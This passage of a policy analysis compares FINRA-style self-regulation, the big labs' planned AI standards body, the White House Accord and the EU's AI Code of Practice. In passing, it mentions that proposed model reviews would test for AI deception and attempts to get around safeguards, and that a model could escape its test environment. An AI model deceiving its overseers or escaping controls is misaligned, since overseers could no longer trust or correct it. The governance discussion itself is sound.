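The Court had already decided in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) that the standards body itself can be liable. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of its main competitor was also vice-chairman of the society's committee on heating boilers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking whether a device with a time delay, like Hydrolevel's, met the society's safety code. The chairman then prepared the society's reply, which suggested that such a device did not, and the competitor's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers. The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Court held it liable because these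 volunteers had acted with the authority it appeared to give them.

Labs that write a testing standard together run similar risks. If three closed labs voted for a test that open-weight models could not pass, and cloud providers then refused to host any model that failed it, an open-weight developer could sue the labs and possibly the standards body. The developer would normally have to show that the harm to competition outweighed the standard's benefits. A veto for the founding labs would weaken their legal position. Allied's lawyer conceded that the company could not have claimed immunity if the association's rules had given steel makers a veto over changes to the code.

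A 2004 federal law limits what a successful plaintiff can recover from a standards body to actual losses, rather than three times that amount, if the body notifies the government and uses open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so each lab would still have reason to be careful.

Antitrust law can also obstruct a rule the public would want. As the U.S. Supreme Court observed in Allied's case, companies that agree on a product standard implicitly agree not to make certain products. A private pact between labs to stay below Pachocki's proposed limit on model power would be such an agreement, and it might be illegal even if the labs meant well. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The labs would face much less legal risk if they asked a government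 to impose the limit.

Private lawsuits are a poor remedy for a standard that is too weak. A competitor can sue over a test that shuts it out, but no lab has reason to sue over a test that every lab passes easily. The government can sometimes act instead. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. But officials can bring such a case only if they find out about the agreement and are willing to take on the companies.

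## Government approval of industry-written rules: the FINRA model and the planned AI authority

Rivals who write a standard together run less legal risk if a government agency has to approve it, and the agency can protect outsiders by rejecting self-serving clauses. American stockbrokers have worked this way since 1939. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to copy the brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but without the government agency that approves its rules.

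### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its own members. Congress authorised such bodies for brokers in 1938, and brokers founded the National Association of Securities Dealers a year later. FINRA replaced it in 2007. William O. Douglas, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the late 1930s, wanted the industry to do most of the policing while the government kept "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door".

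FINRA says it oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 individual brokers. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A brokerage that left FINRA would have to give up most of its business, whereas an AI lab can refuse to sign a voluntary code and carry on as before.

Member firms pay for nearly all of FINRA's work, which costs more than $1 billion a year. Each firm pays an annual charge based on its revenue, another for each broker it employs, and a small fee on sales of securities. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, which could tempt it to fine firms for the money. Under its published financial principles, it therefore does not consider fines when setting staff pay, and its board must approve how it spends the fine money.

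FINRA's by-laws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on the board. Of the ten industry seats, small firms elect three, medium-sized firms one and large firms three, and the other three go to particular kinds of business. A public governor can't have a significant business relationship with a broker, but someone who left a brokerage more than a year ago can qualify. The board itself picks the public governors, so brokers can't vote them out, but investors have no vote either.

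A new rule usually starts with FINRA's staff, who consult committees of member firms and often publish a draft for comment. Once the board approves the text, FINRA files it with the SEC and explains its purpose and likely effect on competition. The SEC publishes the filing, and anyone can comment, usually for 21 days. The SEC may approve the rule only if it finds that the rule is consistent with the Securities Exchange Act, which requires FINRA's rules to protect investors and the public interest without burdening competition unnecessarily.

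The SEC has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and with extensions the process can take up to 240 days. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also add to, delete or change FINRA's existing rules through its own rulemaking.

FINRA can fine or suspend its members, expel firms and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

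### What the power to approve is worth

An agency that can only approve or reject a text has less influence than it might seem. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in a 1978 study of officials who put budgets to a vote. Suppose an agency wants 1,000 hours of testing for each new model and an industry body wants 200. The agency will accept any proposal from the industry body that is at least as close to 1,000 as the rule already in force. If there is no rule, rejecting the proposal would leave the requirement at zero hours, so the agency will accept 200.

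More generally, if the existing rule requires q hours and the agency wants g, it will accept anything between q and 2g − q.

| Hours under the existing rule | Proposals the agency would accept | What the industry body proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2,000 | 200 |
| 700 | 700 to 1,300 | 700, which changes nothing |
| 1,500 | 500 to 1,500 | 500 |

An excessive old rule also helps the industry body, as the last row shows, because the agency would accept 500 hours to replace it. An agency with the power to amend could set the requirement at 1,000 hours in all three cases. But its staff would need to know that 1,000 is the right number, and most of the people who could tell them work for the labs.

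An agency can also reject a weak proposal and wait for a better one. Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customer complaints from their public records, and in 2020 FINRA proposed tighter conditions for this. State regulators and investors' advocates told the SEC that the conditions were too weak, and FINRA withdrew the proposal in 2021. The version that the SEC approved in 2023 requires a unanimous decision by three arbitrators and lets state regulators oppose a broker's request. Public comment and the SEC's power to veto the proposal led to a stronger rule, but the old rule stayed in force in the meantime.

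Without a federal law on frontier AI, an agency that could only veto proposed rules would be in the first row of the table. It would also have no statute to judge a proposal against, whereas the SEC has one for FINRA's rules.

### FINRA's record

The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, published a critique of FINRA in September 2026, and the history of brokers' self-regulation gives critics plenty of evidence. The worst episode involved FINRA's predecessor, at a time when dealers on the Nasdaq market quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices, from which dealers profit, at 25 cents or more.

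The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had failed to enforce its rules against these dealers, who had too much influence over it. The association promised to spend $100 million more on enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. The SEC had reviewed the association's rules for decades, but the rules were not the problem, and reviewing their text could not have revealed what two academics found in price data. An agency that approves AI standards would therefore also have to check how the standards body enforces them.

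In *The Self-Regulation of Investment Bankers* (2014), law professor Andrew Tuch found that FINRA rarely disciplined the bankers who advise companies on mergers. At around the same time, Delaware's courts were finding serious conflicts of interest in large deals. In 2014, one court held RBC Capital Markets liable for its conduct while advising the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale. The lack of FINRA cases therefore probably doesn't mean that the bankers behaved well. FINRA may have reasoned that large companies can sue for themselves and that small investors needed its attention more.

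The evidence on ordinary brokers is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Of the advisers who lost their jobs after misconduct, 44 per cent found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA could presumably have barred more of them. But the study was possible only because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records.

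FINRA's defenders stress its money and expertise. Without it, the SEC would have to examine thousands of firms at taxpayers' expense or leave many of them unexamined. A government agency would not necessarily do better. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff, and its staff examined his firm, but they did not discover his fraud before it collapsed in 2008.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

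American courts have long been wary of laws that give companies power over their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, fix wages and hours for the whole industry, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Four years later it upheld a revised coal law under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

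More recently, a dispute over horse racing concerned how much control the government must keep. Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for the sport, and at first the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could only approve or reject them. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress then gave the FTC the power to amend the rules, and in 2024 the same court accepted the rule-writing arrangement but objected to the authority's enforcement powers. Two other appeals courts upheld the whole scheme.

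In June 2025, in a case about telephone subsidies, the Supreme Court ruled that a federal agency may rely on a private body's advice as long as the agency makes the final decision. The Court then sent the horse racing disputes back to the lower courts.

*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* is about FINRA's power to punish firms. FINRA had accused Alpine, a small brokerage in Utah, of taking customers' money through improper fees, and ordered it to stop. When FINRA began fast-track proceedings to expel Alpine for ignoring the order, the firm argued that a private body could not have that power. An expelled firm can appeal to the SEC, but it may go out of business before the SEC decides.

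In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that Alpine was likely to win on this point, and that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court let FINRA's proceedings against Alpine continue, though one of the three judges would have stopped them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which kept the preliminary ruling in place and left the broader challenge to FINRA's powers to the lower courts.

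These cases matter less for a purely voluntary AI body, because it would have no power from Congress that a court could take away. If Congress required every frontier model to pass the body's tests, a federal agency would probably need the power to change the tests as well as reject them. A developer whose model failed could also cite *Alpine* and demand a government review before the model was blocked. The body could answer that blocking one model does not destroy a company the way expulsion from FINRA can, but it might destroy a start-up with only one product.

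### Hassabis's proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed an AI version of FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would work under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. The industry would provide most of its funding, because the body would need to pay for scarce specialists and large amounts of computing power.

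The body would set a threshold on a group of benchmarks, and any developer whose model exceeded it would count as a frontier lab. At first, labs would voluntarily submit new models for review up to 30 days before release. The review would test for hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, including deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it before release in the United States.

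The labs would help develop the first tests. Hassabis recognises that developers could then train their models to do well on those tests, so he wants the body eventually to write its own and keep them secret. He also wants it to replace outdated tests about every three months. But he sets no date for ending the labs' role in test design, and until then the companies being tested would help decide what the tests cover.

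He also doesn't explain who would decide that the procedure was good enough to become compulsory. A lab that expected to fail could keep asking for more trials. He wants independent experts on the board but doesn't say they should outnumber the labs' representatives, as public governors outnumber industry governors at FINRA.

Labs on the board would also have reason to prolong reviews of each other's models by questioning the results. Leading models have typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, so a lab whose model was held two weeks longer than a rival's could lose more than a quarter of its time in the lead. A fixed time limit would reduce the temptation to delay, but reviewers might then have to pass a model they hadn't finished testing.

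### The plan without a government

OpenAI said publicly on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites people familiar with the matter who say the companies' talks began before 12 September, when Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

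Most of the later details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and Stan notes that her outlet did not verify their account. They said the labs first wanted federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The White House had also told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. If consensus required every large developer to agree, any one of them could keep the government out by refusing.

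By 24 September the three labs were going ahead without the government, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, and define what the labs' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a lab. By early December, no reliable report of a launch had appeared.

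| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Reported plan for the Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Compulsory fees from member firms | Mostly from the industry | Not reported; fees from labs if it follows FINRA |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Division of seats not reported |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves them and can amend them | Federal oversight, with no stated approval procedure | No government approval |
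| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion, bars on individuals | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | None reported |

The candidates for senior posts include people with close ties to government or the labs. According to a report relayed by Asianet Newsable, the working group has considered two people for chief executive: Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were reportedly on a shortlist for chair. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, advises the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He knows the subject unusually well, but he would have a stake in any question that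 divided OpenAI from its rivals.

The labs also disagree about whether the new body should test models itself. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want the new body to run additional tests. That would add testers, but the same labs would then fund the tests, write the standards and choose the auditors, which would make separate funding for the specifications even more important.

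After a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the main American chemical trade association required its members to follow a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care, but set no sanctions for ignoring it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, compared the pollution of members and non-members. It found no sign that the code made members improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. Companies that chose to join may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the code did harm. King and Lenox concluded that companies can hide behind a common code if nobody punishes those that ignore it.

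### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report on the labs' private plan, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

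The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to Mondaq, it includes no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, and sets no technical standards for what the auditors must test. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which overlaps with the Standards Authority's planned work.

The signatories added deadlines at a White House meeting on 3 December. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA, but they are due to hire their external auditors a month earlier, so an auditor could start work before the company has settled the standards for the audit. That would at least let the auditor criticise a weak draft before it becomes final.

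Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, because a lab can select any firm to audit it. Desai's own company sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain if the government required accreditation. Londono considers the freedom to choose any auditor a strength, because companies can hire specialists without waiting for a government licensing scheme.

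Londono also argues that the FTC might be able to punish companies that break public promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a lab that falsely claimed to have an external auditor would be taking a real risk. It would be much harder to prove that a lab had broken a promise of "robust" controls. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It first obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order over privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking the order.

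The FTC has begun to use its existing powers. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation of several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. He is also a vice-chair of the White House task force that is considering how to apply existing liability law to AI. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation. If it does, the companies will have written much of the regulation.

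### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, has objected that a standards body led by the biggest labs would be a cartel, an agreement between rivals to restrict competition. Gomez also has a stake, since Cohere competes with those labs and could find their standards expensive to meet, but the objection doesn't depend on his motives. Three competitors would decide which tests a model needs, who may carry them out and what counts as an incident. If customers or insurers began to require the authority's approval, a developer outside the group would have to meet standards its rivals wrote.

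The objection is strongest against a joint slowdown, which Hassabis's proposal allows for if the danger becomes serious enough. Companies that agree to release fewer or weaker models can charge more for the ones they already sell. Customers might be unable to tell a slowdown meant to prevent a disaster from one meant to protect profits. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

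Officials from both parties are also sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Ferguson said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any lab that has a specific concern.

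According to Mondaq, a 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department already allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. Labs could probably tell one another how a model had escaped its test environment with similar legal safety. The statement doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, which would be a good way to find out if the labs' plan is as narrow as they claim.

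Government approval would not fully answer Gomez's objection either. Members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed minimum commissions from 1792 until May 1975, when the SEC ended the practice after supervising them for four decades. The following month the Supreme Court ruled that investors could not challenge the old commissions under antitrust law, because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. Without SEC oversight, antitrust law might have ended the price-fixing sooner.

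### The case for letting the labs start

In Fortune, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, has supported the FINRA model for AI. Its supporters can fairly argue that a private body could use the labs' staff and computers, pay industry salaries, and change its tests much faster than Congress can change a law.

The nuclear industry provides the most encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They knew that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The labs may have a similar shared interest after the incidents of 2026. In 1988, after inspectors had repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the institute complained directly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. But the institute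 was not acting alone, because the government's nuclear regulator had already shut the plant down in 1987 after finding operators asleep on duty.

Government approval makes it harder to update rules quickly. The SEC can take 240 days to decide on one rule, and an agency with the same timetable could not keep up with tests that change every three months. However, FINRA's fee changes and some minor rule changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. An AI standards body could update its tests in this way, and seek full approval in advance for changes to who has to take them or what happens to a model that fails.

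Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, criticizes leaving oversight to the companies. Since at least 2020 he has argued for a new federal agency to oversee digital platforms. Industry and public experts would draft codes of conduct, and the agency would approve and enforce them. A similar arrangement for AI would use the labs' expertise in drafting rules but leave the final decision to a public body.

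Such an agency could take years to create, and Asianet Newsable reports that some company representatives still hope for a government role later. In the meantime, a private standard of 200 hours of testing would protect the public better than none. However, it would do little to strengthen an agency that later had to approve the labs' rules. In the invented example, the agency could fall back on 200 hours instead of zero, but the labs would still propose 200 and the agency would still accept.

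## The EU Code of Practice: drafting by independent chairs

The European Union passed the AI Act in 2024 and put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of the provisions on general-purpose AI. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can perform many different tasks. The EU had outside experts write the detailed rules for these models' developers, called the Code of Practice, between September 2024 and July 2025. None of the experts represented a company that the Code would govern. Their work shows how far independent authors can keep an industry's interests out of a text that the industry still has to accept.

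### What signing gives a company

The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers specific to the models' advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Act describes these duties only in general terms. The Code turns them into 40 measures, five of them on copyright, according to a briefing by EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

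Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. A company that refuses to sign must show that its own methods work equally well. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write that this would take extensive effort.

The Commission also promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* warns that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories know what the regulator will look for, but the regulator could still find that they broke the Act.

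The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €40 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Fines this large give even a lab that dislikes the Code a reason to want a clear way to comply.

### Who could reach the authors

The AI Office appointed thirteen chairs and vice-chairs and opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the participants split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt respectively with identifying systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside companies. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member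 of the European Parliament, chaired the one on internal management.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final text appeared on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. Participants could comment on the drafts but did not vote on them.

| Participant | Part in the drafting |
|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs | Wrote the drafts |
| Model providers | Workshops with the chairs, plus working groups, plenaries and written comments |
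| Civil society groups, publishers, academics and other companies | Working groups, plenaries and written comments; one workshop for civil society after the third draft |
| EU member states | Meetings with the chairs through the AI Board, which represents national governments |
| Public bodies from outside the EU | Observers at the plenary |
| AI Office | Appointed the chairs, ran the process and assessed the result |

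*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with LobbyControl, is the most detailed criticism of this arrangement. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They relied on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous.

They found that fifteen US companies, nearly half of those on the reported list, received invitations to the provider workshops, while about 350 other organisations did not. Sources said the other participants never received the minutes of these workshops, although the organisers had promised to share them. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, so they reacted to other speakers with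 emojis.

Participants generally had two weeks to comment in writing. The third draft came nearly a month late and without warning. A large lab could divide the work among its policy staff, while many civil society groups had one or two people following the whole process. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of individual participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up to find allies.

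Google complained of the opposite problem, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about the headcount, but the chairs did not count votes, so they could give one detailed comment from Google more weight than a hundred short ones from other people. For the same reason, a balance rule would have changed little. The providers had more time with the drafters, which mattered more than numbers.

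Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected the criticism, denying any "structural favouring" and saying that everyone could take part on equal terms. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the process, in which providers attended dedicated workshops in addition to the plenary. The Commission justified these workshops by calling providers the Code's "main addressees". Drafters need to hear from those who must carry out a rule, but that does not justify keeping the minutes from everyone else. Independent academics could have used them to check the companies' claims.

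Access seems to have become more unequal towards the end. In June 2025 Nemitz, a recently retired Commission official, and Oueslati, who works for the non-profit The Future Society, wrote that leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and seen the latest version of the text when others had not. Their article is an opinion piece arguing for a stricter Code, but if they are right, the companies with the most at stake still had access to the drafting during the stage that Elster thinks should be private.

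### The consultants behind the chairs

The AI Office also hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's sources, the three organisations prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. Hundreds of organisations commented on each draft, so whoever wrote the summaries could influence which arguments the chairs noticed.

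All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Accenture, which sells generative AI services and works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members, which each paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

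The two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected the bid because of the consultancies' commercial interests. In 2020 the Ombudsman had warned the Commission about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market they advise on. That case concerned the investment company BlackRock, which the Commission had hired to study sustainability rules for banks.

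The outcome of the complaint about the Code is unclear. The campaigners documented the ties but did not show that a consultant had slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He wanted to know whether the consultants had declared them and whether the Commission had checked. The AI Office could have avoided the question by giving the chairs their own staff or publishing the summaries next to the original comments.

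### How four provisions changed

The published drafts make it possible to follow individual clauses. The quotations from the drafts in this table come from Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison.

| Provision | First two drafts | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "Large-scale, illegal discrimination" is a systemic risk that providers must assess | Moved to "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Not one of the four risks every signatory must assess, but an example of others to consider |
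| Training data from third parties | "Copyright due diligence" | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | A prohibition on "copyright infringing uses of the model" | "Make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" | Technical safeguards, and a ban on infringing uses in the terms of use |
| External evaluation | Independent experts test highly capable models | Required, with exceptions | Required, with exceptions |

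In their lobby papers, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that discrimination belonged on the optional list. The third draft moved it there, so providers would have to check for discrimination only if it could be "reasonably foreseen" and was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

This is better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for New York's RAISE Act, because the companies put the request in writing. It still does not prove that they caused the change. They sent these papers to member states, and the chairs may never have seen them. The chairs may also have reached the same conclusion on legal grounds, since the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and small models can discriminate too.

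The final Code reversed part of the change. Every provider that signs the safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination but can decide for itself that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind.

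The industry fought hardest over the copyright chapter. The lobby group BusinessEurope called it "make or break" in a paper because it touched on how companies collect training data. Google and Microsoft objected that the early drafts would reverse the burden of proof by making them prove they had complied. Authors replied that they usually can't find out whether a company has used their books, so they can't prove anything either.

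The third draft weakened the duty to check datasets obtained from others, and the final measures dropped it. The final Code commits signatories to keeping their web crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have identified as persistent pirates. That does not help an author whose book is in a pirated collection that a company obtained some other way. EU copyright law still applies to such a collection, but the author would have to discover the copying and sue.

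The companies did not win every argument over copyright, even though the third draft had moved towards them on both points. On infringing output, the final text requires "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards, which a regulator can check more easily than "reasonable efforts".

**External evaluation.** Companies also resisted having outsiders test their models, though a non-profit participant told the investigators that this resistance was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The final Code requires providers to have independent external evaluators test highly capable models for systemic risks. A provider is exempt if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days.

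The second exception could excuse many providers while qualified evaluators are scarce. The provider also appoints the evaluator, so it can replace a strict one next time. Still, the chairs kept a requirement that the companies had opposed. This may have been easier than holding firm on training data, because an outside test takes a company some time and money, whereas a full check of its data's sources could raise doubts about the whole dataset.

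### Who signed and who refused

By 1 August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

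Cohere signed the code too. Its head, Aidan Gomez, later compared a standards body led by the biggest labs to a cartel. One signature is weak evidence that independent drafting wins over smaller developers, but they have less reason to fear a text written by academics than one written by their largest rivals. Independent chairs don't sell a model, so they gain nothing from writing a test that only certain companies' models would fail.

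The chairs could do less about interests that all the large providers shared. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials had come to measure the Code's success by the number of big companies that signed, which strengthened the companies' threat not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, five months before the text was final. Weakening the Code after that did not persuade Meta to sign, though it may have helped to keep other providers from dropping out.

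The Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. It had said that during the first year it would treat signatories still implementing the Code as acting in good faith. After that, it planned to supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they followed the Code, and it warned that other providers might receive more requests for information. These powers are only four months old, so it is too early to tell how much signing protects providers or how much refusing will hurt Meta.

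### Approving the text as a whole

The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, one day before the Act's duties for providers began. The Commission could have written common rules if it had found the Code inadequate. But the chairs had delivered the text only three weeks earlier, so rejecting it would have left companies with new legal duties and no agreed guidance on how to meet them.

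This kind of approval can miss possible conflicts with the Act, as a dispute about energy shows. The Act requires providers to keep information on how much energy a model consumes, but the Code exempts them in some circumstances. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption for missing data contradicts the Act.

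The Commission had told him that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend it. In February 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to explain this position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the Commission is right, it resembles the agency in Romer and Rosenthal's model, which has to accept a flawed proposal whenever the alternative is worse.

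In that model, the proposer benefits most from the agency's weakness. Under the labs' planned Standards Authority, the industry would be the proposer. The EU gave that advantage to people outside the industry, which is probably the main benefit of independent chairs. But the chairs used it to write a text that companies would sign, so some of the advantage passed back to the companies. The arrangement also made it hard for anyone to correct a single mistaken clause, whether or not a company had asked for it.

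### The committee that writes the AI Act's standards

The EU uses a different method for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards, and companies' own experts help draft them on a joint committee, JTC 21. Following a standard will give a company more protection than following the Code, because once the Commission has published the reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

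Corporate Europe Observatory and the European Commission disagree about who sits on JTC 21. The Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) identified 143 members, of whom 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55 per cent in total. Only 9 per cent came from civil society. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no official figures. It cited a questionnaire by the committee's own inclusiveness group, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

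Both counts could be accurate if consultants fall into different categories in each. Without the companies and consultancies, the campaigners' count leaves 65 members, or 45 per cent. If only seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, that group would have grown to 72, just over half, and if all 24 had, to 62 per cent. The questionnaire might also have reached a different set of people. But the campaigners' interviewees reported that seemingly separate experts sometimes backed the same point and turned out to work for the same large technology company.

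Outsiders cannot easily check who employs the committee's experts, because the online platform it uses shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not their employer. Under the committee's code of conduct, participants must also not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from the meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory wants the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objects that this would exclude AI providers and deprive the committee of their technical knowledge.

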